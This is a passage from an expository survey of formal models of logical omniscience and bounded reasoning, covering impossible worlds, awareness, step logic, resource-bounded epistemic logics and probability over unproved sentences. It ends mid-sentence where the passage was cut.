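Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe worlds by a condition instead of constructing them in detail. For $k$ numbers whose primality is in question, they use $2^k$ worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers "prime" or "not prime". Every world has ordinary arithmetic, but the labels need not agree with it, so all but one of the worlds are impossible. The agent then discards the worlds that fail a test. A simple test might establish that 3 is prime but not that $2^{24036583} - 1$ is. With more computation the agent can apply a stricter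 test, which leaves fewer worlds, so its knowledge can grow by thought alone, unlike in Kripke's stages.

### The same states, until probability enters

A theorem that Halpern and Pucella trace to Heinrich Wansing and to a 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi shows that all four approaches can represent the same states of knowledge. Take any finite set $F$ of sentences. Each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the sentences in $F$, and this is compatible with any consistent description of the actual world. The constructions are short:

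- For lists, let $C(w) = F$.
- For algorithms, let $\mathsf{A}$ return "Yes" for exactly the sentences in $F$.
- For impossible worlds, let $W'$ contain a single impossible world whose list is $F$.
- For awareness, let $A(w) = F$ and let $W'$ be empty. Every sentence is then true at all the worlds the agent considers possible, because there are none, so awareness alone determines what it knows.

So no principle specific to knowledge is valid in these models. The valid formulas are exactly the propositional tautologies, with each $K\varphi$ treated as an atom.

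An agent that considers no world possible is peculiar, though. If $W'$ must contain at least one world where the laws of logic hold, awareness models and impossible-worlds models both rule out knowing both $p$ and its negation, since that world would have to make both true. An agent that knows that it knows φ must then also know φ in an impossible-worlds model, but not in an awareness model, where its awareness set can include "I know φ" and leave out φ. The requirement doesn't affect models that define knowledge by lists or algorithms, since those definitions don't use $W'$.

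Adding probability makes the gap much wider. Let each world in $W'$ have a weight, with the weights adding to 1, and let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the worlds where it is true. The laws of logic hold at every world of an awareness model, so the ordinary laws of probability hold too. Equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and Ben must give $q$ probability 1. Awareness limits what he knows about his probabilities but doesn't change them.

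Those laws can fail in a model with impossible worlds. Suppose Ben gives weight 3/4 to the world where $q$ is true and 1/4 to the impossible one. $P(p)$ and $P(p \to q)$ are both 1, and the other probabilities depend on what else is on the impossible world's list.

| Also on the impossible world's list | $P(q)$ | $P(\neg q)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| $\neg q$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
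| $q$ and $\neg q$ | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

Halpern and Pucella prove that when all the worlds in $W'$ may be impossible, the probabilities of different sentences need not be related, though each must lie between 0 and 1. A known sentence must still have positive probability. So the approach can represent someone who gives each possible value of an unknown digit of π a probability of 1/10, even though this assignment is incoherent. But it gives no reason to prefer the second row of the table to the third.

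### How much closure to keep

Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describe the difficulty as a choice between two bounds. The lower bound is that knowledge must have some logic. For example, nobody can know that Jones and Smith are both late without knowing that Jones is late. The upper bound is that knowledge is not closed under entailment. A person can know the Peano axioms without knowing Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, even if the axioms entail it.

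Unrestricted lists and impossible worlds respect the upper bound but violate the lower bound. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls this overfitting, because a modeller can match any data by adding one more world. According to Rossi, Williamson objects that the method matches data "in a cheap way which typically brings no insight".

In Levesque's 1984 theory of explicit belief, an agent believes some, but not all, logical consequences of its beliefs. The theory replaces worlds with situations, in which an atom can be true, false, both or neither, and the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts. An agent explicitly believes what is true in every situation it considers. It therefore believes "φ and ψ" exactly when it believes "ψ and φ", and if it believes a conjunction, it believes both parts.

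However, modus ponens fails. "If $p$ then $q$" here means "not $p$, or $q$". In a situation where $p$ is both true and false and $q$ is not true, Ben's premises are both true but his conclusion is not. Levesque also showed that when sentences are conjunctions of disjunctions, a computer can quickly check what follows from an agent's explicit beliefs.

The agent still believes everything that follows in this weaker logic, however long the derivation, so a weaker form of logical omniscience remains. The explanation of Ben's ignorance is also odd. On this account, he misses $q$ because he takes seriously a situation where the digits both do and don't add up to 18, when he has merely not put two thoughts together. Jens Christian Bjerring has argued that excluding only the obviously impossible worlds does not solve the problem either, because chains of obvious steps then restore full closure.

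### Topics, frames of mind and lost knowledge

Hawke and colleagues think the problem remains unsolved partly because agents fail to be omniscient for several unrelated reasons. They set aside how much an agent can compute and ask what follows just from someone knowing something.

One reason people may not explicitly know something their knowledge entails is that it involves a subject matter they have no concept of. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, King William III of England might have known that England could avoid war with France. This entails that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William had no concept of nuclear weapons. Another reason is that knowledge is fragmented. Jones knows that Mary's home is in New York, that Fred's is in Boston, and which of the two cities is further north, but he has not realised that Mary must travel north to visit Fred.

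The remaining reason is that making an inference can destroy knowledge. Suppose a taxpayer knows from careful checking that her return contains no mistake. In a separate frame of mind, she also knows that her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake, and that the report is wrong if the return contains none. When she considers these together, she reasonably begins to doubt her own checking. Instead of learning that the report is wrong, she no longer knows that the return is correct.

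In the formal model, each frame of mind $i$ has a set of worlds $v(i)$ and a topic $t(i)$:

$$K_i\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad t(\varphi) \leq t(i) \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is true at every world in } v(i).$$

Here $\leq$ means "is part of", and the topic of a compound sentence is the combined topics of its parts. The agent knows φ if it knows φ in at least one frame. Knowing "φ and ψ" implies knowing φ, as the lower bound requires, but knowing φ does not imply knowing "φ or ψ", since ψ may introduce a new topic. If Ben knows $p$ in one frame and $p \to q$ in another, he need not know $q$ in either.

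Once both premises are in the same frame, he knows $q$, because knowledge within a frame is closed under modus ponens. Hawke and colleagues themselves point out an awkward result of this kind. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true and knowable without observation. The disjunction "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not" has the same topic as the conjecture, and both are true in all worlds, so anyone who knows the disjunction knows the conjecture.

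Hawke and colleagues consider allowing worlds where the conjecture is false, which would be mathematically impossible. This doesn't help with someone who knows the disjunction together with the Peano axioms, if the axioms entail the conjecture. A counterexample would need a logically impossible world, and they are reluctant to allow those because doing so could lead back to arbitrary lists. They suggest that a person can count as knowing a conjunction while knowing its parts in different frames of mind. This may be how people use the word "know", but a mathematician working on the conjecture presumably has the axioms and the question in one frame of mind, and by the clause for $K_i$ she would already know the answer.

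In a chapter written with Sven Rosenkranz, Rossi argues that accounts of this type make knowledge too easy to acquire. A trefoil knot, the simplest true knot, is necessarily chiral, meaning that nobody can deform it into its mirror image. A person can recognise a trefoil without knowing this. But because every trefoil is chiral, "this shape is a trefoil or it is chiral" entails that the shape is chiral, and its topic includes chirality. On these accounts, anyone who knows the disjunction therefore knows that the shape is chiral. Someone who recognises a trefoil would need only to understand the word "chiral" to know that the shape is chiral, without a proof. Rosenkranz and Rossi consider impossible worlds the most promising repair, but conclude that a version of the problem remains. They also cite a 2024 objection by Bjerring and Mattias Skipper that a related account by Berto and Peter Hawke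 keeps closure under known implication.

### Unnoticed premises and missing concepts

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, object that Fagin and Halpern's definition gives agents too much explicit knowledge. They imagine two students whose exam asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned all the facts they need, but only one has them all in mind. The other does not think of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so she never reaches a step that the proof requires. She still implicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, and the question makes her aware of that proposition, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she knows it explicitly.

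Kubono and Tojo therefore treat two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent when they differ only in atoms the agent is unaware of. The second student cannot distinguish the actual world from one where the missing step is false, and from that world she cannot rule out a third where the angle is not 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge requires a statement to be true in every world along such a chain, so she does not explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees. Kubono and Tojo show how to embed Fagin and Halpern's logic in theirs, which is more expressive. In the new logic, explicit knowledge implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but having both no longer implies explicit knowledge.

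This accounts for premises the agent has not thought of, but not for inferences it has not made. Awareness is defined on atomic propositions, so if Ben explicitly knows $p$ and $p \to q$, he is aware of $q$. Since $q$ is also true throughout his chain of worlds, he explicitly knows $q$ as well. Kubono and Tojo say they do not address the case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate because the search is too large.

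Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, start from ignorance instead of knowledge. They distinguish being ignorant whether φ is true, not knowing a truth φ, and believing φ false when it is true. Under the usual definition, an agent is ignorant whether φ when it can access both a world where φ is true and one where φ is false, so it is never ignorant whether a theorem of logic is true. Kubyshkina and Petrolo also count an agent as ignorant if it fails to grasp the topic of φ. William III, who had no concept of nuclear war, can then be ignorant whether even the tautology "England can avoid nuclear war with France, or it cannot" is true.

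The new condition makes no difference to an agent that grasps the topic, so the model still cannot represent someone who understands every part of a long tautology but does not know whether it is true. Much the same problem arises with people who wonder about the $10^{100}$th digit of π, since they understand the question completely and lack only the calculation.

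## Models in which each inference is a step with a cost

People who wonder about the $10^{100}$th digit of π lack only a calculation, and each step of that calculation is easy. An agent that never misses an easy consequence of what it knows is therefore logically omniscient, because chains of easy steps lead to the hard consequences too. For this reason, some logicians treat each inference as an event that happens at some point and uses up some resource, rather than asking which consequences an agent knows automatically.

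### Why easy consequences cannot be free

Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, considers an agent that knows everything it can infer by applying a rule once to what it knows. Given a proof from premises it knows, such an agent knows each line in turn, including the conclusion, however long the proof. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, point out that this result requires only that each single step be easy, whatever one's theory of belief, and that is hard to deny for a rule like modus ponens.

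Bjerring also proves a version about worlds. An impossible world is blatant if it contains a contradiction or if one application of a rule produces one. An agent with some logical skill should rule out blatant worlds but might still consider subtler ones possible. For example, a world where $p$, $p \to q$ and $q \to r$ are true but $r$ is false is blatant, even though deriving a contradiction from these four sentences seems to take two steps. This is because Bjerring assumes that worlds are maximal, meaning that for every sentence, a world contains either the sentence or its negation. The world must therefore contain $q$ or "not $q$". If it contains $q$, then $q$ and $q \to r$ give $r$ in one step, which contradicts "not $r$". If it contains "not $q$", then $p$ and $p \to q$ give $q$ in one step, which contradicts "not $q$".

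The general proof starts from a maximal world that is not blatantly impossible. Such a world must treat "not" and "if" exactly as their truth tables do. Making its atoms true and all other atoms false then makes every sentence in the world true, so the world is possible, and no maximal world is subtly impossible.

This theorem does not apply to a world that leaves $q$ undecided. The first argument still does, because an agent that considers such a world possible does not know $q$, which follows from its premises in one step. Any agent that is not logically omniscient must miss some easy consequence. The philosopher Mark Jago accepts this but finds it bizarre, and proposes that it is never determinate which easy consequence an agent misses. That seems wrong for Ben, who had definitely not yet concluded that 9 divides 2,457.

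Bjerring and Skipper's own answer is that skill in logic is an ability, which a person can have without already believing everything they could easily infer. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, can answer at once when asked whether the streets are wet. The question prompts the inference, so the quick answer does not show that the person already believed the streets were wet.

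### Reasoning as an action

Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, had proposed much the same idea in 1997. Accepting a rule, on Duc's view, means being able to use it, so each rule should have its own operator. With $\langle MP \rangle$ for "after applying modus ponens", the principle for Ben becomes

$$Kp \wedge K(p \to q) \to \langle MP \rangle Kq.$$

Longer arguments need sequences of rules. An agent that knows "$p$, and if $p$ then $q$" can come to know "$p$ and $q$" by splitting the conjunction, applying modus ponens and joining the results. Duc found a logic with all these operators unwieldy, and thought that most applications need only the outcome of the reasoning. He therefore replaced them with a single operator $\langle F \rangle$, "after some course of thought", and its companion $[F]$, "after any course of thought". The main axioms are

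$$K\varphi \wedge K(\varphi \to \psi) \to \langle F \rangle K\psi \qquad \text{and} \qquad K\varphi \to [F]K\varphi,$$

together with one stating that the agent can come to know each axiom of propositional logic. Suppose an agent knows $p$, $p \to q$ and $q \to r$. By the first axiom, it can come to know $q$. By the second, it will still know $q \to r$ at that point, so it can go on to $r$. Two courses of thought in a row count as one, and the result is $\langle F \rangle Kr$.

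Duc restricts the second axiom, that the agent doesn't forget, to sentences without negated claims about knowledge, because "I do not know $r$" may be true now and false after some thought. For the same reason, the logic has a principle that an agent can come to know that it knows something, but no matching principle for ignorance.

Duc's agent need not know anything else that follows from what it knows. It is not even a theorem that an agent that knows "φ and ψ" also knows φ. But if φ implies ψ in propositional logic, and neither sentence mentions knowledge, an agent that knows φ can come to know ψ. Duc thus avoids both logical omniscience and the opposite fault, an agent with no logical ability.

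The operator $\langle F \rangle$ does not measure how long the thought takes. The agent can come to know both "$p$ or not $p$" and a tautology in 300 atoms after some thought, even if the second takes longer than the age of the universe. Duc also did not give a satisfactory account of the structures his axioms describe, so he could not say whether the list was complete.

In step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed in the 1980s, modus ponens takes one time step. If the agent believes $\varphi$ and $\varphi \to \psi$ at step $i$, it believes $\psi$ at step $i + 1$. An agent that starts with $p$, $p \to q$ and $q \to r$ at step 0 therefore believes $q$ at step 1 and $r$ at step 2. It also has a belief about the current step, which it must keep updating, and it can notice that it did not believe $r$ one step earlier. Tracking time matters to a planner with a deadline,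 since the time left shrinks while the planner thinks.

An agent in step logic can drop beliefs it held earlier. When it believes both a sentence and its negation, it can record the conflict and stop carrying them forward, so a step logic could represent how mathematicians gave up Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. However, the agent applies every applicable rule at every step, so its beliefs can multiply very quickly, and most of them may be irrelevant to the question it is working on.

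Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina, in work from 2006 and 2007, supplied Kripke structures for logics like Duc's. Each state has a finite set of sentences that the agent knows there, and a transition between states can represent one application of a rule. In the running example, the first state has only the three premises, one transition leads to a state that adds $q$, and a second leads from there to a state that adds $r$. These states resemble the stages in Kripke's picture of growing knowledge, except that his stages were closed under intuitionistic consequence and these states are not closed under anything. "The agent can come to know $r$" means that some path leads to a state whose set contains $r$. Ågotnes and Alechina also have an operator for knowing at most a given set of sentences. Without it, a description of what an agent knows would always leave open what the agent does not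 know.

### A model with costs and a budget

Nothing in the models so far prevents an agent from taking a path with two transitions rather than one. Solaki's *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021) adds a limit by returning to operators for particular rules and giving each rule a cost. An agent can apply a rule only if it has enough resources to cover that cost.

A rule $\rho$ here is a particular inference, such as the one from $p$ and $p \to q$ to $q$, and not modus ponens in general. This allows two uses of modus ponens to differ in difficulty, for example because one has longer premises. The modeller chooses a set of resources, such as time and memory, and a function $c$ that gives each rule a cost in units of each resource. A model is then a tuple

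$$M = (W^P, W^I, f, V_P, V_I, R, cp).$$

- $W^P$ and $W^I$ are the possible and the impossible worlds.
- $f(w)$ is the set of worlds, of either kind, that the agent considers possible at $w$.
- $V_P$ gives the atoms true at each possible world, where compound sentences follow the usual clauses. $V_I$ gives each impossible world a list of everything true there, compound sentences included.
- $R(w)$ is the set of rules that the agent has available at $w$.
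- $cp$ is the agent's capacity, one number for each resource.

The agent knows φ when φ is true at every world in $f(w)$. Solaki imposes five conditions. No impossible world lists both a sentence and its negation. Every possible world is in its own $f(w)$, so the agent knows only truths. The available rules never lead from truth to falsehood at a possible world. An agent that has a rule at one possible world also has it at every possible world it considers possible from there. Whenever an impossible world lists the premises of a rule and adding the conclusion would not produce an open contradiction, the model contains a world that differs only by adding the conclusion.

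Applying a rule $\rho$ changes the model. The possible worlds in $f(w)$ stay as they are, since their truths are already closed under logic. What happens to an impossible world $u$ depends on its list:

- If some premise of $\rho$ is missing, $u$ stays.
- If all the premises are there and the conclusion would openly contradict something on the list, the agent discards $u$.
- Otherwise, a world that lists the conclusion as well takes the place of $u$.

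The capacity drops from $cp$ to $cp - c(\rho)$. Writing $M^\rho$ for the changed model, the clause for the new operator is

$$M, w \vDash \langle \rho \rangle \varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad cp \geq c(\rho), \ \rho \in R(w) \text{ and } M^\rho, w \vDash \varphi,$$

where $\geq$ must hold for every resource separately. An agent that knows the premises of a rule, has the rule and can afford it will therefore know the conclusion after applying it. Before that, it need not.

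For the running example, let $p$, $q$ and $r$ all be true at the actual world $w$. The agent considers $w$ possible, and also an impossible world $u$ that lists only $p$, $p \to q$ and $q \to r$. It knows these three sentences, but neither $q$ nor $r$, because $u$ does not list them. The agent has two rules. It can use $\rho_1$ to infer $q$ from $p$ and $p \to q$, and $\rho_2$ to infer $r$ from $q$ and $q \to r$. Applying either rule takes one unit of time.

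| Budget | Rules applied, in order | Added to the list of $u$ | Newly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\rho_1$ | $q$ | $q$ |
| 1 | $\rho_2$ | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | $\rho_1, \rho_2$ | $q$, then $r$ | $q$ and $r$ |
| 2 | $\rho_2, \rho_1$ | $q$ | $q$ |

With a budget of one, $\langle \rho_1 \rangle Kq$ is true but $\langle \rho_1 \rangle \langle \rho_2 \rangle Kr$ is false, because the first rule uses the whole budget. With a budget of two, both are true. The second and fourth rows follow from the definition, which lets an agent apply a rule whose premises it lacks. Doing so uses a unit of the budget and changes nothing else, so the order of the steps matters as well as their number.

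Solaki's example has two resources, time and memory, and includes an inconsistent world. Someone sees two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and knows that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The first card shows an A and the second a 7. The person can infer by modus ponens that the first card has an even number on its back, and by modus tollens (from "if A then B" and "not B", conclude "not A") that the second has no vowel. The person starts with five units of time and four of memory. Modus ponens uses one unit of time and modus tollens three, and each uses two units of memory. Making both inferences leaves one unit of time and no memory.

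At the start, this person considers possible a world where the second card has a vowel, which conflicts with the rule about vowels. Applying modus tollens would add "no vowel" to that world's list, making it contradictory, so the person would discard the world. Reasoning can therefore rule out a world whose impossibility was hidden, as well as fill in missing sentences. With only three units of time, the person could make either inference but not both.

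Experiments support giving modus tollens a higher cost than modus ponens, since people find it harder, but the particular numbers are only illustrations. Psychologists disagree about why some deductions are harder. Some point to the number of steps in a mental proof, others to the number of situations a person has to picture, and Solaki deliberately leaves the choice open. Until someone makes that choice, the model can represent almost any pattern of success and failure. The definition of a rule would even allow a single inference from $p$, $p \to q$ and $q \to r$ to $r$, and nothing relates its cost to the costs of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. Subtraction also suits time better than memory, because a person who has finished an inference can usually reuse the memory it took up, whereas in the model that memory is gone.

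Solaki finds axioms that prove exactly the logic's valid formulas. The method replaces the impossible worlds that the agent considers possible with a single set of the sentences true at all of them, much like an awareness set. A first version of the approach appears in Solaki's master's thesis, *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (2017). *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* (2019) also has actions by which an agent learns or forgets a rule, so practice in logic can change what the agent is able to infer.

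*Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) assigns costs to observations rather than inferences. In such a model, Zoe would use up some of her budget by looking over the fence into the yard, but none by drawing conclusions from what she saw. This limits how quickly she can remove empirical uncertainty, but it does not explain logical uncertainty.

### Counting steps instead of pricing them

Bjerring and Skipper use a simpler measure, the number of rule applications. Their operator $\langle n \rangle B\varphi$ means that the agent believes φ after some chain of at most $n$ inferences. An $n$-expansion of an impossible world keeps every sentence on that world's list and adds only sentences that $n$ applications of the agent's rules can derive from the list. A possible world's only $n$-expansion is itself. The formula $\langle n \rangle B\varphi$ is true when every world the agent considers possible has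 an $n$-expansion where φ is true.

In the running example, $\langle 1 \rangle Bq$ and $\langle 2 \rangle Br$ are true, but $\langle 1 \rangle Br$ is false if modus ponens is the agent's only rule. Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem is that if a conclusion follows from some premises in $n$ steps, and the agent can reach those premises in $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ steps, then it can reach the conclusion in $m_1 + \cdots + m_k + n$ steps. For instance, an agent that can come to believe $p$ in one step and $p \to q$ in two can come to believe $q$ in $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. If the rules are complete for propositional logic and the number of steps is unlimited, the agent can reach every propositional consequence of its beliefs.

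The modeller chooses the rules and the number of steps, $n$, that counts as easy, so $n$ can be larger for a trained logician than for a first-year student. Solaki objects that nothing justifies drawing the line at $n$ rather than $n + 1$, and that counting steps ignores the differences between them. These objections are fair, but someone also has to supply the costs and the capacity in Solaki's model. Their advantage is that an experiment could measure them by timing people on single inferences.

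The two models also count steps differently. Suppose only two worlds are compatible with what an agent believes, and both are logically impossible. One lists only $a$ and $a \to c$, and the other lists only $b$ and $b \to c$. The agent believes none of these sentences, because none is on both lists. But $c$ follows in one step at each world, so by Bjerring and Skipper's definition the agent can come to believe $c$ in one step, using a different argument at each world. In Solaki's model the agent applies the same rule at every world. Adding $c$ to both lists would therefore take two rules, one for each pair of premises, and each would have its own cost, which is closer to what reasoning by cases involves.

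### Levels of difficulty

In models that count steps, a long argument is a hard one. Another tradition measures difficulty by how often a reasoner has to suppose something it does not know. Marcello D'Agostino, Marcelo Finger and Dov Gabbay presented the main version, depth-bounded Boolean logic, in 2013. At depth 0, the agent uses only information it actually has. It may conclude B from "A or B" and "not A", or from "if A then B" and A. The agent can therefore derive $r$ in the running example at depth 0, and it could also derive the conclusion of a chain of a thousand conditionals.

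Now suppose the agent knows only $p \to r$ and $\neg p \to r$. These also entail $r$, but the agent cannot derive it at depth 0, because it knows neither $p$ nor $\neg p$. It has to suppose $p$ and derive $r$, then suppose $\neg p$ and derive $r$ again. This case split raises the depth to 1. If one of the cases needs another split, the depth is 2, and so on.

For each fixed depth, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows, provided that the suppositions come from a suitably limited set, such as the parts of the premises and the conclusion. The exponent rises with the depth. Every classical propositional consequence can be derived at some depth, because an agent that splits on every atom checks all combinations of truth values. But no single depth is enough for all of them unless P = NP.

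Hector Levesque, Gerhard Lakemeyer and others have built logics of limited belief on a similar principle. These logics have a separate belief operator for each level, $B_0, B_1, B_2$ and so on. At level 0, the agent simplifies its disjunctions by removing any part it knows to be false. Each further level allows one more split into cases. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain that this matters for giving machines common sense because what a machine can act on depends on the reasoning specified for it as well as on the everyday facts written down in a formal language.

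In propositional logic, these levels behave like depths in that each is tractable and together they recover every classical consequence. Versions of limited belief also exist for languages with "for every" and "there is". Reasoning at each level can be decidable in these languages, even though first-order consequence is not. So no algorithm could calculate, for an arbitrary first-order question, a level high enough to settle it. Such an algorithm, together with a decision procedure for each level, would decide first-order consequence, which Church and Turing showed is impossible.

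These levels fit some kinds of difficulty well. A puzzle that requires three nested suppositions feels harder than a long chain of forced moves, and for a computer the number of cases can double with each supposition, while a chain only gets longer. The levels fit the digit of π badly, because the difficulty there lies entirely in the number of steps. Running a program involves no suppositions, since each state determines the next. If the premises described every state of the run in propositional logic, an agent at level 0 would already know the digit. The agent could derive it in time polynomial in the length of the premises, but with any known method of calculation the premises would be astronomically long.

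In 2006 Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test, based on proof size, for logics of knowledge rather than individual agents. A logic passes if, whenever it proves a claim that the agent knows φ, φ has a proof whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of that claim. In standard epistemic logic the agent knows every tautology, and "the agent knows φ" is only one symbol longer than φ, so the logic passes only if all tautologies have proofs of polynomial size. NP would then equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. On the usual assumption that the two differ, standard epistemic logic fails the test.

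Justification logic, which Artemov developed, passes because a knowledge claim there has to include a reason. The formula $t\!:\!\varphi$ means that $t$ is a justification for φ, and the law for modus ponens is

$$t\!:\!(\varphi \to \psi) \to (s\!:\!\varphi \to (t \cdot s)\!:\!\psi).$$

If $s$ justifies $p$, $t$ justifies $p \to q$ and $u$ justifies $q \to r$, then $t \cdot s$ justifies $q$ and $u \cdot (t \cdot s)$ justifies $r$. Each inference lengthens the justification, so a claim to know a remote consequence is also long. The test guarantees that a short knowledge claim has a reasonably short proof, but not that an agent could find the justification.

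### Choosing a step, and guessing before it

An agent in one of these models can waste its budget. In the table for the running example, two of the four sequences use a unit on a rule whose premises the agent does not yet have. An agent with 20 available inferences and a budget for ten has $20^{10}$ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. Solaki's model determines the outcome of each, and Duc's $\langle F \rangle Kr$ is true if some course of thought leads to $r$, but neither gives a rule for choosing a sequence. Trying them one by one would take far more computation than the budget allows. In step logic, the agent avoids the choice by making every inference at once, but no agent with limited memory could do this for long. A theory of how to choose would need a way to estimate the value of a computation before the agent carries it out.

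The agent also has no opinion about a conclusion it has not reached. With a budget of one, it ends up knowing $q$ but neither $r$ nor "not $r$". It treats $r$, which is one step away, the same as an unrelated conjecture that nobody has any idea how to prove. Solaki lists probabilistic reasoning as future work. Weighting the worlds, as Halpern and Pucella do, would give the agent a probability for $r$ but no reason to prefer one value to another. An inference budget does not provide a reason either, even for the digit of π, where 1/10 is plainly a more sensible probability for a 7 than 9/10.

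## Assigning probabilities to unproved sentences, and the limits on computing them

The laws of probability relate the probabilities of different sentences, but they assume an agent that already knows every implication. In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good proposed requiring $P(A) \leq P(B)$ only when the agent has found that $A$ implies $B$, so its probabilities can change as it thinks. Hacking's 1967 version replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. An outcome is possible for a person until they know it is false, and their bets need only avoid a guaranteed loss across the outcomes that are possible in this sense.

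Good's rule suits real mathematicians better than full coherence does. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) repeats an example from Gaifman. The seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne believed that $2^{67} - 1$ is prime. It is not, and his belief, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1. Mersenne was not irrational by Good's rule, because he had not found the implication.

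Suppose an agent has $P(A) = 0.7$ and $P(B) = 0.4$, and then discovers that $A$ implies $B$. The rule requires a change, but lowering $P(A)$ to 0.4, raising $P(B)$ to 0.7 or moving both to 0.55 would satisfy it. Setting $P(A)$ to 0.01 and $P(B)$ to 0.99 would also satisfy it.

Bayesians usually revise probabilities by conditioning, which means discarding the outcomes that the new information excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. Here the agent discards "$A$ and not $B$". The result depends on the probability it previously assigned to "$A$ and $B$", which could have been anything from 0.1 to 0.4.

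| $P(A \wedge B)$ before | $P(A)$ after | $P(B)$ after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In each row $A$ has become less probable and $B$ more probable, because the discarded outcome is one where $A$ is true and $B$ is false. Demski's argument in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* relies on this effect. Someone who shows an agent only genuine proofs, but chooses which ones, can make a statement less probable by proving that it implies many others, or more probable by proving that many others imply it. For example, the Banach–Tarski paradox may have weakened people's belief in the axiom of choice by showing that the axiom implies one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original.

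### Discovering that a theory explains a known fact

Logical discoveries also change what scientists believe about the world. By 1859 astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and this made him more confident in the theory. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians cannot explain why. Let $h$ be the theory and $e$ the shift. Scientists already knew $e$, so $P(e) = 1$ and $P(h \wedge \neg e) = 0$. Hence

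$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h \wedge e)}{P(e)} = P(h),$$

and evidence that everyone already has cannot support a new theory. This is the problem of old evidence.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber replied that in such cases the scientist does learn something new, namely that $h$ entails $e$. A logically omniscient agent could never learn this, because it would know what a theory entails as soon as it considered it. Garber concludes that logical omniscience is not a harmless idealisation even in an account of empirical learning. He also thinks it absurd to call people irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above one million while excusing them for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

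Garber rejects Good's approach, partly because an agent that merely restores coherence after the discovery could just as well lower $P(h)$ as raise it. He instead treats "$h$ entails $e$" as a sentence in its own right, with a probability between 0 and 1, on which the agent can condition. The agent has to respect propositional logic, which treats this sentence as an atom, so its uncertainty about the entailment is not incoherent. Writing $A \vdash B$ for the sentence "$A$ entails $B$", Garber adds one constraint to connect it with its meaning:

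$$P(A \wedge B \wedge (A \vdash B)) = P(A \wedge (A \vdash B)).$$

An agent that is certain of $A$ and of $A \vdash B$ is therefore certain of $B$.

Suppose the agent gives $h$ probability 0.2, $h \vdash e$ probability 0.3, and both together probability 0.12. Learning the entailment raises the probability of $h$ to $0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4$. If the joint probability were 0.03 instead, learning it would lower the probability of $h$ to 0.1. Garber's constraint allows both cases, since any assignment satisfies it when $e$ is already certain. Garber shows that a logical discovery can support a theory, but whether it does depends on probabilities that the agent must already have.

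The philosopher Ellery Eells thought the general idea sound, but objected that support from discovering that $h$ entails $e$ is not the same as support from $e$. Garber's account may explain why Einstein's confidence rose when he did the calculation. But once Einstein knew both the entailment and the shift, both had probability 1 and neither could raise $P(h)$ any further. Physicists still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. Garber had set this part of the problem aside, assuming that $e$ counts as evidence if it would have raised $P(h)$ for someone who did not already know it. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no approach of Garber's kind can solve the problem, but that an ordinary Bayesian solution is available. Others have extended Garber's approach to theories that explain a fact without entailing it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style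 solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

### Gaifman's condition on universal claims

Garber's agent needs initial probabilities. One way to get them is to choose a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, which by Gaifman's theorem is equivalent to choosing a coherent assignment. One model of Peano arithmetic is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The non-standard models also satisfy all the axioms, but they contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number.

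Because of the extra elements, a general claim about numbers can be false in a non-standard model even when it holds for each ordinary number. One example is the claim that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves every instance of this claim, because a computer can check that any particular number encodes no such proof, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove the general claim. There are therefore non-standard models in which an extra element satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1". A coherent agent could put all its probability on these models, and would then be certain of each instance and certain that the general claim is false.

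In 1964 Gaifman introduced a condition that prevents this:

$$P(\forall x\, \psi(x)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(\psi(0) \wedge \psi(1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \psi(n)).$$

The probability of a universal claim equals the probability that all its instances are true. The agent in the example must now be certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Gaifman's condition also allows an agent to learn general claims from their instances. By the definition of conditional probability,

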